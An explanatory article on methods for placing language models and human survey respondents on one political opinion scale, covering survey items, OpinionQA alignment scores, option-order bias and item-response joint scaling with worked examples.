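# Placing language models and human survey respondents on one opinion scale

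## What it means to put a model and a person on the same scale

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer the questions that pollsters put to the public. In the early 2020s, researchers began giving models and people the same questions and using the answers to estimate where a model stands among Democrats and Republicans, younger and older voters, or members of Congress. The methods come from political science, where scholars have tried since the 1960s to compare legislators with the citizens who elect them. Both kinds of comparison face the same problem, because two sets of scores can rise and fall together perfectly without showing who stands to the left of whom.

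### A question about assault rifles

In 2022 the Cooperative Election Study (CES), a survey of about 60,000 Americans, asked respondents whether they supported or opposed a ban on assault rifles. More than 85 percent of Democrats and about a third of Republicans supported it. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked a set of language models 46 CES questions, telling each model to pretend to be a US voter and to answer in a single word. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, supported the ban and opposed easier permits for carrying a concealed gun.

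GPT-4o is to the left of the average Democrat on guns only in a trivial sense if we judge by the ban alone. If support scores 1 and opposition scores 0, GPT-4o gets 1 and the average Democrat gets somewhat less. By that measure, most Democrats are also to the left of the average Democrat, because they support the ban and score 1 too. A single respondent can only score 0 or 1, while a group's average can fall anywhere in between. The comparison starts to be meaningful with more questions, including some that divide Democrats, because respondents can then differ by degrees.

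Survey researchers call each such question an item. An item has a fixed set of answer options. The CES example has two, but items often have four or five, ordered from "a great deal" to "not at all", sometimes with a neutral option or a way to decline. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built OpinionQA, a collection of Pew Research Center items for testing models. They explained that survey items suit this purpose because experts choose the topics and work on the wording, people from many demographic groups have already answered, and a multiple-choice question can go into a prompt (the text that a model receives) almost unchanged.

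A demographic group here is the set of respondents who share a recorded trait, such as a party, an age band or a religion. Its answer to an item is a distribution, the share of members who chose each option. Some kinds of people answer surveys more readily than others, so pollsters give respondents weights that restore the proportions of the population. YouGov, a polling company, weighted an October 2023 poll of 1,500 citizens, which included questions on gun laws, by traits such as gender, age, race, education and past vote. If college graduates make up half of a sample but a third of the population, each graduate counts as 2/3 of a person and everyone else as 4/3. If 70 percent of the graduates and 52 percent of the others support a ban, the raw figure of 61 percent becomes 58. Figures for "the average Democrat" are weighted in this way.

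Even with good weights, one item is a poor guide to where anyone stands. Stanford's *Assault Weapons and High-Capacity Magazines*, a digest of American polling, lists several 2022 polls on banning them, with support ranging from 49 to 63 percent. The polls differed in wording and in the people sampled, but the spread is wide for what is nominally one policy. Individuals' answers to single items are also erratic. Lewis and Tausanovitch (2013), in *Has Joint Scaling Solved the Achen Objection to Miller and Stokes?*, cite earlier research in which voters looked much more ideological when scholars combined several items instead of relying on one.

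Researchers therefore reduce many items to one number per respondent, called a latent position or ideal point. "Latent" means that they infer the position from the pattern of answers rather than observing it directly. The crudest method scores each conservative answer +1 and each liberal answer −1 and takes the average. For their comparison with voters, Aldahoul and colleagues used principal component analysis, which weights each item so that the score captures as much of the variation in the answers as possible. On the 46 CES items, the score captures 32 percent of that variation. It leaves out the rest, such as a Democrat's liking for guns or a Republican's support for more healthcare spending, so two respondents with the same score can disagree on many items.

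Researchers add the labels "left" and "right" after they compute the scale. In *Representation*, Bartels, Clinton and Geer (2013) point out that analysts who compute scores from votes in Congress look at the dimension their procedure recovers and then name it liberal–conservative, though nothing in the procedure guarantees that it has to do with ideology. That name looks reasonable for the CES scale, since strong Democrats average about −3 and strong Republicans about +4.2. "Left" on this scale in effect means "in the direction of the answers that strong Democrats give".

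### Getting an answer from a model

A researcher records the option a person picks, but has to choose what to record from a model. A language model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the step.

One approach is to let the model write a reply and record which option the reply names. A setting called temperature controls how random the reply is. At higher temperatures, the model picks less probable tokens more often, so the same question can produce "Support" one time and "Oppose" the next. Aldahoul and colleagues set the temperature to zero, at which the software takes the most probable token each time. Replies can still vary at zero, but when they repeated the questions, the median agreement between runs was above 0.95 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement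 and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Santurkar and colleagues used a model's next-token probabilities instead of its written replies. They labelled the answer options with letters, took the probability the model gave each letter, and rescaled the probabilities to add up to one, leaving out the option to refuse. Suppose a model gives 0.42 to the letter for "Support", 0.28 to "Oppose", 0.10 to "Refused" and the remaining 0.20 to tokens that name no option. They would record 60 percent support (0.42/0.70) and 40 percent opposition (0.28/0.70). The refusal rate is a separate figure, 0.10 out of the 0.80 given to all three options, or 12.5 percent.

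The two methods give different results for this imaginary model. At temperature zero, it supports the ban ten times out of ten, just as a model with probabilities split 99 to 1 would. Its probabilities show that it is close to undecided, so they give more information about near ties. But they cover only the first token of an answer, not whatever else the model might have written, and researchers need access to them, which companies do not always give.

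A model's score also depends on which version answers. Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large amount of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and isn't trained specifically to answer questions. They then train it on examples of instructions followed well and on human judgements about which replies are better. This produces an instruction-tuned model, the kind used in public chatbots. Aldahoul and colleagues gave the CES items to both versions of three models from 2024 (Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B). On the 2022 items, the tuned versions all scored around −2.75, near the strong-Democrat average of −3.06. The base versions scored further to the right, Llama by 1.0 point, Falcon by 2.9 and Qwen by 3.4. Qwen's difference is nearly half the distance between the average strong Democrat and the average strong Republican.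 The comparison covers only three model families, but in all three the base version scored to the right of the tuned one, on both the 2022 and 2024 items.

They had to leave out a fourth base model, Mistral Nemo, because it chose the first option on every item. Its answers would still have given it a position on the scale, but that position wouldn't have reflected any views on issues such as guns or taxes.

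### Legislators and their constituents

The classic study in this line is Miller and Stokes (1963), *Constituency Influence in Congress*. Right after the 1958 congressional election, researchers at the University of Michigan interviewed the sitting House member, any opponent, and a sample of constituents in each of 116 districts. Miller and Stokes combined these interviews with the members' recorded votes to find out how far members did what their districts wanted.

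The problem with single items was acute here, since most constituents knew almost nothing about the bills before Congress. But both constituents and members seemed to have a general view of how far government should go, which influenced their answers to particular questions. So Miller and Stokes built three broad scales, for social welfare, American involvement abroad and federal protection of Black Americans' civil rights. On each scale they ordered the members by their votes and the districts by their constituents' average score, then computed the correlation between the two. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of scores rise together along a straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. The correlation was about 0.3 for social welfare, −0.09 for foreign involvement and nearly 0.6 for civil rights.

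As Lewis and Tausanovitch recount, the political scientist Christopher Achen argued in 1978 that a correlation, however high, does not show that members stood close to their districts. By his argument, the last figure does not show that they were fairly close on civil rights. An invented example with five districts illustrates this. Higher numbers are more conservative.

| District | Average constituent | Member in legislature A | Member in legislature B |
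|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 6 | 1 |

In legislature A, the correlation between members' positions and their districts' is 1, but every member is 4 points to the right of their district's average. In legislature B, the correlation is only 0.8, but no member is more than 1 point away. Achen proposed measuring distance by squaring the gap between a member and the district's average. By that measure A scores 16 and B averages 0.8, so B is far closer to its voters despite its lower correlation. Bartels and colleagues point out that even a very strong correlation cannot rule out that the whole legislature is more conservative, or more liberal, than the public.

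Switching to distances does not solve the problem, because subtracting one column from another makes sense only if both use the same units and the same zero. Suppose the scores for legislature A come from roll-call votes, the constituents' scores come from interviews, and the vote scale runs 4 points too high. Then the 4-point gap between members and their districts is a measurement error, and they actually agree exactly. The correlation is 1 whether or not the gap is real.

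Lewis and Tausanovitch give the algebra. Let members' positions depend on district opinion *x* as

member = γ₁ + γ₂*x* + error,

and suppose that researchers have only a rescaled measure of district opinion, *x\** = δ₁ + δ₂*x*, where δ₁ and δ₂ are unknown. If they run the same regression on *x\**, they get a slope of γ₂/δ₂ and an intercept of γ₁ − γ₂δ₁/δ₂. Stretching the opinion scale to twice its length halves the apparent responsiveness of the members, although nobody has changed a vote. All that the slope can still establish is whether there is any relation at all.

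To say that a model is to the left of the average Democrat is to make a claim about distance, so Achen's objection applies in full. A model's scores could rise and fall with the Democrats' from issue to issue, and that would not show which of the two is further left. Giving both the same items lets researchers attempt joint scaling, which estimates both sets of positions on one scale. Miller and Stokes had used similar questions for members of Congress and their constituents, but their figures compared only the two orderings, and they noted that "pro" and "con" in their scheme stood for relative opinion.

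### Answers and beliefs

A roll-call scale places legislators by their votes, whether or not those votes reflect their convictions. Miller and Stokes compared members' votes with the views they gave in confidence. On foreign involvement, the two correlated at 0.75 among members who said their votes had expressed their real views fairly well, but at only 0.04 among those who said their votes had expressed them poorly.

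Aldahoul and colleagues take this behavioural reading of models' positions. By a model's ideology they mean a fairly stable pattern of expressed positions, and they make no claim about beliefs or inner states. Santurkar and colleagues deny that models have opinions of their own and hold that a model reflects the opinions of the humans involved in designing it. That may well be right, but neither the scaling methods nor the behavioural reading depends on where the pattern comes from.

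This reading limits how far a model's position can be generalized. People have reasons to be at least roughly consistent, since contradictions make them uncomfortable, they belong to parties and other groups, and others remember what they said. Aldahoul and colleagues point out that models face none of these pressures, and that a model's answers depend heavily on the wording of the prompt, the role it assigns and settings such as temperature. On their account, a model has many answer distributions, one for each role and set of instructions, whereas a scale of legislators assumes a single ideology behind each member's votes.

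On their CES scale, GPT-4o is well to the left of the average strong Democrat. On the behavioural reading, this means that GPT-4o, when instructed to answer as a US voter one word at a time, gave more uniformly liberal answers to those 46 items than the average strong Democrat did.

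## Agreement with a group is not a position

OpinionQA, the best-known comparison of language models with survey respondents, measures how similar a model's answers are to a group's and averages the similarity over many items. Santurkar and colleagues built it from Pew survey questions. A typical result is that a model is closest to liberals. This does not place the model or the group on a scale, because a model can be closest to liberals while being to their left, to their right, or without any consistent position.

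### How OpinionQA measures agreement

The 1,498 items come from 15 polls that Pew ran between 2017 and 2021, each with roughly 2,500 to 10,000 respondents. Some concern guns, abortion or immigration, while others have little to do with politics, such as whether organic vegetables are healthier than ordinary ones or how often people worry about their debts. Santurkar and colleagues sorted the respondents into 60 groups by twelve traits, including party, income, religion and marital status. For every item, they computed one weighted distribution of answers for the American public and one for each group.

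They tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs on the items. Four were base models, and five had been tuned on instructions or human feedback. The models ranged from 350 million to 178 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). All are now several generations old, so their scores are of historical interest.

Santurkar and colleagues used the 1-Wasserstein distance to compare a model's rescaled option probabilities with a group's answers. This distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving a share *s* of the answers by *k* options counts as *s* × *k*. They numbered the options in order, leaving out refusals and moving a final hedging option such as "neither" to the middle. Suppose everyone in a group answers "a great deal". A model that always answers "a fair amount" is one step away, and one that always answers "not at all" is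 three steps away. Measures that ignore the order of the options would place both models equally far from the group.

For ordered options, the distance is easy to compute from running totals. If *F*(*k*) is the share of answers at option *k* or below, then

*W* = |*F*₁(1) − *F*₂(1)| + |*F*₁(2) − *F*₂(2)| + … + |*F*₁(*N* − 1) − *F*₂(*N* − 1)|.

On an item with *N* options, *W* can be at most *N* − 1. Dividing by that maximum puts all items on the same footing, and the alignment score is

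alignment = average over items of [1 − *W* / (*N* − 1)].

A score of 1 means the two distributions are identical on every item. A score of 0 means that on every item one side always chose the first option and the other always chose the last. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, later used the same formula to compare models with national populations.

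Santurkar and colleagues derived three measures from the score, including representativeness and steerability. Representativeness is a model's alignment with the public, or with one group, when the prompt contains only the question. Steerability is its alignment with a group when the prompt also describes that group, for example by telling the model to pretend to be a Democrat. They tried three ways of describing the group and, for each item, kept the one that brought the model closest to the group's real answers. Steerability is therefore a best case that depends on already knowing those answers.

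Consistency is the share of topics on which the group closest to the model is also the group closest to it overall. For example, a model that is closest to liberals overall and on three quarters of the topics, but closest to conservatives on the rest, has a consistency of 0.75 for ideology.

### What the nine models scored

Each of the 60 groups was closer to the American public than any model was. Most models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change. The comparison favors the groups, because the public's answers include theirs.

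The pattern differed between base and tuned models, as shown by the scores of OpenAI's ada, a small base model, and its text-davinci-003, a much larger model tuned on human feedback.

| Respondents | ada | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.810 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.791 | 0.711 |
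| Family income under $30,000 | 0.833 | 0.692 |
| Family income of $100,000 or more | 0.807 | 0.708 |
| Less than high school | 0.835 | 0.684 |
| Postgraduate | 0.800 | 0.716 |
| Aged 18–29 | 0.828 | 0.700 |
| Aged 65 or over | 0.800 | 0.698 |

The base models were closest to moderates and people on low incomes, while text-davinci-003 was closest to liberals, the well-off and the highly educated. Santurkar and colleagues suggested that base models resemble the people who write on the internet. They noted that the groups closest to OpenAI's tuned models resembled the mostly young and college-educated workers whose feedback OpenAI had reported using. They also said that all the models represented people aged 65 or over poorly. That holds for ada, but text-davinci-003's score with this group was only 0.002 lower than its score with people under 30.

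Prompts that described a group usually brought a model's answers closer to that group's, though not in ada's case. Models still agreed with some groups more than others. With these prompts, text-davinci-003 had an agreement score of 0.773 with liberals and 0.748 with conservatives on 500 items that Santurkar and colleagues had picked because groups often disagreed on them.

Surprisingly, ada agreed more than text-davinci-003 with every group in the table, including liberals, and had the highest score of all nine models with each of the five ideological groups. It also had the highest consistency, at 0.622. A model with 350 million parameters is unlikely to have modeled American opinion most accurately, so something else probably explains its scores.

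### An answerer with no opinions

On an invented item with four ordered options, 60 percent of Democrats choose the first option, 30 percent the second, 10 percent the third and nobody the fourth. For Republicans, these shares are reversed. The public is half Democrats and half Republicans, so its shares are 30, 20, 20 and 30 percent.

Suppose a model gives each option a probability of 0.25 whatever the question. Moving 0.05 from the second option to the first and 0.05 from the third to the fourth would make its answers match the public's. The distance is therefore 0.1, and the alignment score is 1 − 0.1/3, or 0.967. Democrats score only 0.667 with the public. A model that always chooses the first option is on the same side as most Democrats, but it scores just 0.5 with the public. The table gives the scores of these two models and two others.

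| Model | Shares for options 1 to 4 | Score with Democrats | Score with Republicans | Score with the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.967 |
| Always the first option | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.833 | 0.167 | 0.500 |
| Mild Democratic lean | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.833 | 0.500 | 0.833 |
| Bunched in the middle | 0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.833 |

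By this measure the model without opinions is the most representative of the four. It would also appear to favour some groups over others, scoring high with a group whose members split evenly over the options and low with a group whose members mostly agree at one end of the scale. Since the model has no opinions, this ranking would depend entirely on how the groups answered.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, found that many real models behave rather like this. They gave 43 models 25 items from the American Community Survey, a yearly government survey that asks about facts such as sex, health insurance and whether the person has given birth in the past year. The models tended to favour whichever answer was labelled A. To correct for this, the researchers presented the answers in many orders and averaged the results.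 The base models' averaged answers were spread almost evenly across the options on every item, including the one about giving birth, to which most Americans answer "no".

Averaging over answer orders helps produce this result. A model that always picks A will choose every answer equally often if each answer is listed as A equally often. An even spread is still a fair description of that model's opinions, because it is responding to the letter and not to the answer. The instruction-tuned models varied more from item to item, but they too were closer to an even spread than to the census. GPT-4 came nearest to the human answers, but it was closer to the census than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 items.

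Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then measured how evenly each group's answers were spread in the Pew polls behind OpinionQA. They used entropy, which is zero when everyone picks the same option and highest when all options are equally popular. Groups with higher entropy had higher alignment with almost all the models. People on low incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics had the most even answers in their categories, and these were the groups that Santurkar and colleagues had found closest to the base models. People aged 65 or over and widowed people had the least even answers and were among the groups that seemed poorly represented.

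Santurkar and colleagues checked their results by shuffling the answer options, and the ranking of groups barely changed. This check is inconclusive, because a model that spreads its answers evenly across the options will produce the same ranking however the options are ordered.

Evenness explains much less about text-davinci-003. The model usually put nearly all its probability on one option, and it was closer to rich respondents than to poor ones, although poor respondents' answers were more even. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggested that the tuned models' apparent shift toward liberal, educated and wealthy groups could come from biases about the order and labels of options. Later results with other methods make this hard to defend as a full explanation, though it was a reasonable suspicion in 2023.

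An even spread is also a useful baseline for steered models. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) measured the average distance between an even spread and the answers of 22 demographic groups on OpinionQA's contentious items. The distance was 0.178, compared with 0.031 for a fresh sample drawn from the human respondents. They then tried OpinionQA's three ways of describing a group on four Llama and Mistral models. In 5 of the 12 combinations, the steered model was further from the groups than the even spread was. When they trained the models directly on other survey results, the distance fell to about 0.1, so the groups' answers were at least partly predictable.

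### Distance without direction

Even for a model that does respond to the questions, an alignment score measures only its distance from a group, not its position on the scale. In the invented example, two models score 0.833 with Democrats. The one with a mild Democratic lean is to the right of the average Democrat, and the one that always chooses the first option is to the left if that option is the liberal one.

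On a single item, the answers show which model is which, and so do the models' scores with Republicans. This is much harder to tell over 1,498 items, because the distance has no sign. A gap to the left on one item and a gap to the right on the next add up instead of cancelling out. A model that is slightly left of the Democrats on every item can get the same score as one that is left of them on half the items and right of them on the other half. The ranking of groups may show that both models are closer to Democrats than to Republicans, but not whether either is to the left of the average Democrat.

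The score also does not distinguish a difference in average opinion from a difference in how much answers vary. The model with a mild Democratic lean and the model whose answers cluster in the middle both score 0.833 with the public. If the options are numbered 1 to 4, the public's average answer is 2.5. The leaning model averages 2.0, so its score is lower because of its stance. The other model averages exactly 2.5, but its score is just as low because it rarely gives the extreme answers that many people give.

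The scores also lack a unit that carries over from one study to another. The gap of 0.06 between text-davinci-003's scores with liberal and very conservative respondents would amount to 0.18 of a step on items with four options. But the score gives the item on organic vegetables as much weight as an item on gun laws. If researchers added a hundred items on which liberals and conservatives agree, the gap would shrink even if nobody's political views had changed. Principal component analysis and the other scaling methods avoid this problem by giving little weight to items that do not separate respondents along the scale.

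Researchers can use the score to compare groups for one model on one set of items. If the groups' answers are about equally spread, a higher score with liberals than with conservatives means that the model's answers are more like those of liberals.

### Newer models and European respondents

The political pattern that Santurkar and colleagues found in OpenAI's tuned models has lasted. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) ran OpinionQA on GPT-4.1, released in 2025. It scored 0.717 with liberals and 0.660 with conservatives, and 0.709 with Democrats and 0.662 with Republicans. These figures are close to those of text-davinci-003, though the gap between liberals and conservatives is a little wider. Aldahoul and colleagues, using a different survey, also estimated that tuned models are near strong Democrats. Because the two methods have different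 weaknesses, their agreement makes it unlikely that option-order bias fully explains the pattern.

The evidence on base models is less settled. The three that Aldahoul and colleagues placed near the political centre mixed liberal and conservative answers at least as much as the median voter did. A position near the centre is ambiguous in the same way as a high representativeness score, because a model could have moderate opinions or no opinions and still be placed there.

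Some recent base models clearly do better than an even spread. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested three pairs of base and tuned models from the Qwen and Olmo families on 59 four-option items from a 2019 Pew poll on the economy. They let the models reply in their own words and had another model sort the replies into the answer options. Using replies instead of letter probabilities removes the bias toward the letter A. They compared the results with the answers of the public and of six groups, such as Democrats and Protestants, that they described to the models in the prompt.

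Their average distances, divided by 3, convert to alignment scores. An even spread scores 0.81, the base models 0.85 to 0.86, and the tuned models 0.77 to 0.81. The base models' lead over an even spread is real but modest. On a second measure, which ignores the order of the options, they score better than an even spread in only 11 of 21 comparisons. The old scores for ada come from a different and larger set of items, but they are close to 0.81, the score of an answerer with no opinions.

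The tuned models in this test also exaggerated the differences between groups to about twice their real size, while the base models shrank them to about 70 percent. When the prompt describes a group, a model's answers can therefore shift in the right direction but by too much or too little.

The age pattern is hard to find in some newer results. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) asked five models to state how people's answers would be distributed, rather than to answer the questions themselves. On a scale of 0 to 100, Claude 3.5's alignment was between 92 and 93 for all four age groups and lowest, at 88.8, for people who had not finished high school. These scores reflect what a model can report about public opinion, and a political scientist might score as well whatever their own views.

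The most detailed evidence for Europe comes from *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026), which uses the European Social Survey's interviews with 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024. The researchers put the survey's questions on values and opinions to ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, asking each question 20 times and keeping the most frequent answer. They scored each model's agreement with each respondent as 1 minus the gap between their answers, as a fraction of the scale, averaged over the items that every model answered.

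The models agreed more with people who had more education, higher incomes and less religious commitment. Agreement differed by 0.039 between respondents who found it easiest to manage on their household income and those who found it hardest, and was 0.051 higher for Protestants than for Muslims. The gap between Sweden and Bulgaria, the countries at the two ends, was larger, at 0.090. Differences between countries hardly shrank when Wightman and colleagues reweighted the samples to give every country a similar social make-up. Some models were closer to the young and others to the old.

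These results extend OpinionQA's findings on education and income to newer models and another continent, but they depend partly on the mix of items. The survey includes several questions about gay rights and equality between the sexes, which most of the models either refused to answer or answered liberally. Wightman and colleagues suggest that these questions may account for much of the gap between religious and non-religious respondents. When they restricted the analysis to 21 items on personal values, such as the importance of tradition or of helping others, country also made less difference for most models.

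*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) also uses this round of the survey, but to test simulated respondents. As its title indicates, their answers followed assumptions about countries rather than individual attitudes.

In the person-by-person score, the answerer with no opinions is a model that always picks the midpoint. It is never more than half the scale away from anyone, so it scores fairly well with everyone and best with people who avoid extreme answers. Wightman and colleagues describe Claude Opus 4.7, Mistral Large and Claude Opus 4.6 as tending toward middle answers, and these three have the highest overall scores, from 0.70 to 0.75. GPT-5.5 scored 0.58. Wightman and colleagues also found that the overall scores changed noticeably when they resampled the models' replies, and they conclude that a single score means little by itself.

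The differences between groups were more stable. Wightman and colleagues tested whether response habits could explain them by calculating how a hypothetical model that always chose the midpoint would score with each group. Its scores did not match the main differences they had found by education, income and religion, although they acknowledge that a preference for extreme or moderate answers may explain part of the result in some groups.

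## How shared items produce a common scale

To place respondents on a scale, researchers need to know how conservative a person has to be before "yes" becomes the more likely answer to each item, and how sharply the item divides people on either side of that point. An alignment score doesn't account for either, but researchers can estimate both from the answers. If two groups have answered some of the same items, researchers can also work out where one group stands relative to the other.

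### The two-parameter model

The usual method comes from educational testing, where examiners use a set of answers to estimate both the ability of each pupil and the difficulty of each question. Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004), in *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*, developed the version for legislatures that most joint-scaling studies use. For a respondent at position *x*, the probability of answering yes to an item is

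Pr(yes) = Φ(β*x* − α).

Higher values of *x* indicate more conservative opinions. Φ turns any number into a probability, which is the share of a standard bell curve below that number, so Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) is 0.84 and Φ(−1) is 0.16. Each item has its own α and β, which are the same for every respondent and define a curve called the item response function.

The cut point is α/β, the position at which yes and no are equally likely. β, the discrimination, measures how much the answer depends on the respondent's position. One unit to the right of the cut point, the probability of a yes is 0.58 if β is 0.2, 0.84 if β is 1, and 0.999 if β is 3. If β is 0, everyone has the same probability of saying yes, so the answers can't be used to infer anyone's politics. Lewis and Tausanovitch give the example of a question about ice cream flavours. β is negative when yes is the liberal answer, as it is for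 a ban on assault rifles.

Some studies replace Φ with a logistic curve, which has a similar shape and makes little difference for votes in legislatures, according to *The Issue-Adjusted Ideal Point Model* (Gerrish and Blei, 2012). Using only one number per person is a stronger assumption. Gerrish and Blei fitted a one-dimensional model to House votes from 2009 and 2010, and it reproduced 98 percent of them. But it got only 80 percent right for Ron Paul, a Texas Republican who opposed military involvement abroad, and 83 percent for Baron Hill, an Indiana Democrat who supported gun rights. Both men voted consistently within each policy area, but their views did not fit a single order from left to right.

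### Placing one respondent

Suppose a survey has three items, all with β = 1, that ask whether to spend more on the police (α = −1), cut income tax (α = 0) and abolish the Department of Education (α = 1). Because β is 1, each item's cut point equals its α. A respondent answers yes to the first two items and no to the third.

If this respondent were at 0, the probabilities of the three answers would be Φ(1) = 0.84, Φ(0) = 0.5 and 1 − Φ(−1) = 0.84. Their product, 0.35, is the likelihood of position 0. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that, among people at the same position, answers to different questions are unrelated. Two nearly identical questions about one gun law would violate this assumption, and multiplying their probabilities would count a single opinion twice.

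The table gives the likelihood of several positions for this respondent and for another who said yes to everything.

| Position | Yes, yes, no | Yes, yes, yes |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.08 | 0.002 |
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

Of these positions, 0.5 fits the mixed answers best, and a finer search gives a best fit of about 0.61. Positions 0 and 1 are both more than three quarters as likely as the best one, so three answers give only a rough estimate of someone's position.

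Researchers normally estimate the cut points and discriminations together with the positions, by searching for the values that make the whole table of answers most probable. If a respondent did not answer an item, that cell drops out of the calculation. Lewis and Tausanovitch treat abstentions and "don't know" answers the same way as questions a person never received.

The respondent who said yes to everything has no best position, because the likelihood keeps rising toward 1 as the position moves right and never peaks. More items like these would not help, but an item extreme enough to get a no from this respondent would, because it would limit how far right the respondent could be.

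Bayesian methods avoid the problem by using a prior, a distribution that describes where respondents are likely to be before anyone looks at their answers. The software multiplies the likelihood by the prior and reports a typical value of the result, such as its peak or average. With a bell-shaped prior centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the peak for the all-yes respondent is at 1.07. Increasing the standard deviation to 2 moves that peak to 1.81, but moves the mixed respondent's peak only from 0.34 to 0.51.

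Clinton and colleagues say their Bayesian procedure can be applied however extreme the legislators' voting records are. It does give everyone a position, but when a respondent's answers all fall on the same side, the researchers' choice of prior largely determines how extreme that position is. A chatbot that gave the liberal answer to all 46 CES items would belong at the left end of the scale, but researchers could not tell from its answers how far left to place it.

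### Joining two scales

Positions have no natural zero or unit, so researchers often set the average position to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. This is harmless for one group, but if they do it separately for senators and voters, the average senator and the average voter will both be at 0 whatever their politics.

Let *x\** be a senator's position on the senators' own scale and *x* the same senator's position on the voters' scale. The two are related by

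*x* = δ₁ + δ₂*x\**,

where δ₁ shifts the scale and δ₂ stretches it. If senators have only voted on bills and voters have only answered other questions, the data contain no information about δ₁ or δ₂. We could move every senator 10 points to the right and move the cut points of all the bills with them. Each senator would still have the same probability of voting yes on each bill, and nothing would change for the voters, who never voted on those bills. Software with a prior may still print positions for both groups, but the prior alone would determine the distance between them.

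A single shared item is enough to fix both constants. Substituting the senator's position into the two-parameter model gives

β*x* − α = β(δ₁ + δ₂*x\**) − α = (βδ₂)*x\** − (α − βδ₁).

On the senators' own scale, the same item has parameters β\* and α\*. Therefore β\* = βδ₂ and α\* = α − βδ₁, which rearrange to

δ₂ = β\*/β and δ₁ = (α − α\*)/β.

Lewis and Tausanovitch's draft prints the formula for δ₁ with its sign reversed, which contradicts their own equation for α\*.

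Suppose the voters' answers give α = 0.5 and β = 1 for the shared item, and the senators' votes give α\* = 0.1 and β\* = 2. Then δ₂ = 2 and δ₁ = 0.4, so a senator at 1 on the senators' scale is at 2.4 on the voters' scale. Both positions give the same probability of a yes, Φ(1.9) ≈ 0.97, because 2 × 1 − 0.1 and 2.4 − 0.5 both equal 1.9. If δ₁ were −0.4, the senator would be at 1.6 on the voters' scale, and the probability there would be 0.86 instead of 0.97.

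The item's cut point is 0.05 on the senators' scale and 0.5 on the voters' scale, so these two numbers represent the same position. The discriminations show that one unit on the senators' scale equals two units on the voters' scale.

The common scale depends on the common-item assumption that a bridging item has the same item response function for both groups. With one bridging item, no data could contradict the assumption, because some shift and stretch will always make the two sets of parameters match. A second bridging item makes the assumption testable, because it gives its own values of δ₁ and δ₂, which should agree with the first pair apart from sampling error.

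Bridging items also need to discriminate well, because both formulas divide by β. An error of 0.05 in α\* moves every senator by 0.05 if β is 1, but by 0.5 if β is 0.1. An item that has little to do with politics is therefore a poor link, even if both groups understand it the same way.

Shared respondents can also link scales. Two people whose positions are known on both scales give two equations, which is enough to find δ₁ and δ₂ if their positions differ. Scholars comparing the House with the Senate use members who moved from one to the other, assuming that their views stayed the same. Surveys are unlikely to include identifiable senators, and language models have no voting record in Congress, so comparing survey respondents or language models with members of Congress relies on shared items.

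A bridging item can be about a politician or party instead of a policy. Saiegh (2015), in *Using Joint Scaling Methods to Study Ideology and Representation*, linked 11,245 survey respondents in 18 Latin American countries through their ratings of politicians known across the region, such as Fidel Castro, Hugo Chávez and Barack Obama. Saiegh also compared voters with legislators in Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Peru, using surveys in which both groups had placed the same political figures and parties on a ten-point left-right scale.

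### Voters and Congress on one scale

Much of this work is modeled on *Leapfrog Representation and Extremism* (Bafumi and Herron, 2010), a study of American voters and their representatives. It combined the roll-call votes of two Congresses, from 2005 to 2008, with answers from the 2006 edition of the survey now called the CES. Some respondents had said how they would vote on actual bills, such as the renewal of the Patriot Act, if they were members of Congress. Bafumi and Herron treated these answers as votes and used one pair of item parameters per bill for both voters and legislators. They acknowledge that they could not have linked the two groups without this assumption.

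Other survey questions had no counterpart in Congress, such as whether it was reasonable to use the military to secure the oil supply. These questions helped place respondents relative to one another. Bafumi and Herron also needed links between the House, the Senate and President George W. Bush.

| Groups | What linked them |
|---|---|
| House and Senate | 26 conference reports (final versions of bills that both chambers vote on) and four members who moved from the House to the Senate |
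| Congress and the president | Bush's public positions on bills |
| Congress and voters | Survey questions about actual bills |
| The president and voters | Survey questions about actual bills and a question about approval of Bush |

For the approval question, they assumed that Bush approved of himself.

The resulting table had 8,848 rows, one for each person, and 4,391 columns, one for each vote or question. It held 1.65 million answers, which filled only about 4 percent of the cells. Lewis and Tausanovitch, who later obtained the data, counted 17 questions that linked survey respondents to officials. The average respondent had answered eight of them. The distance between voters and Congress therefore depended on a small number of questions.

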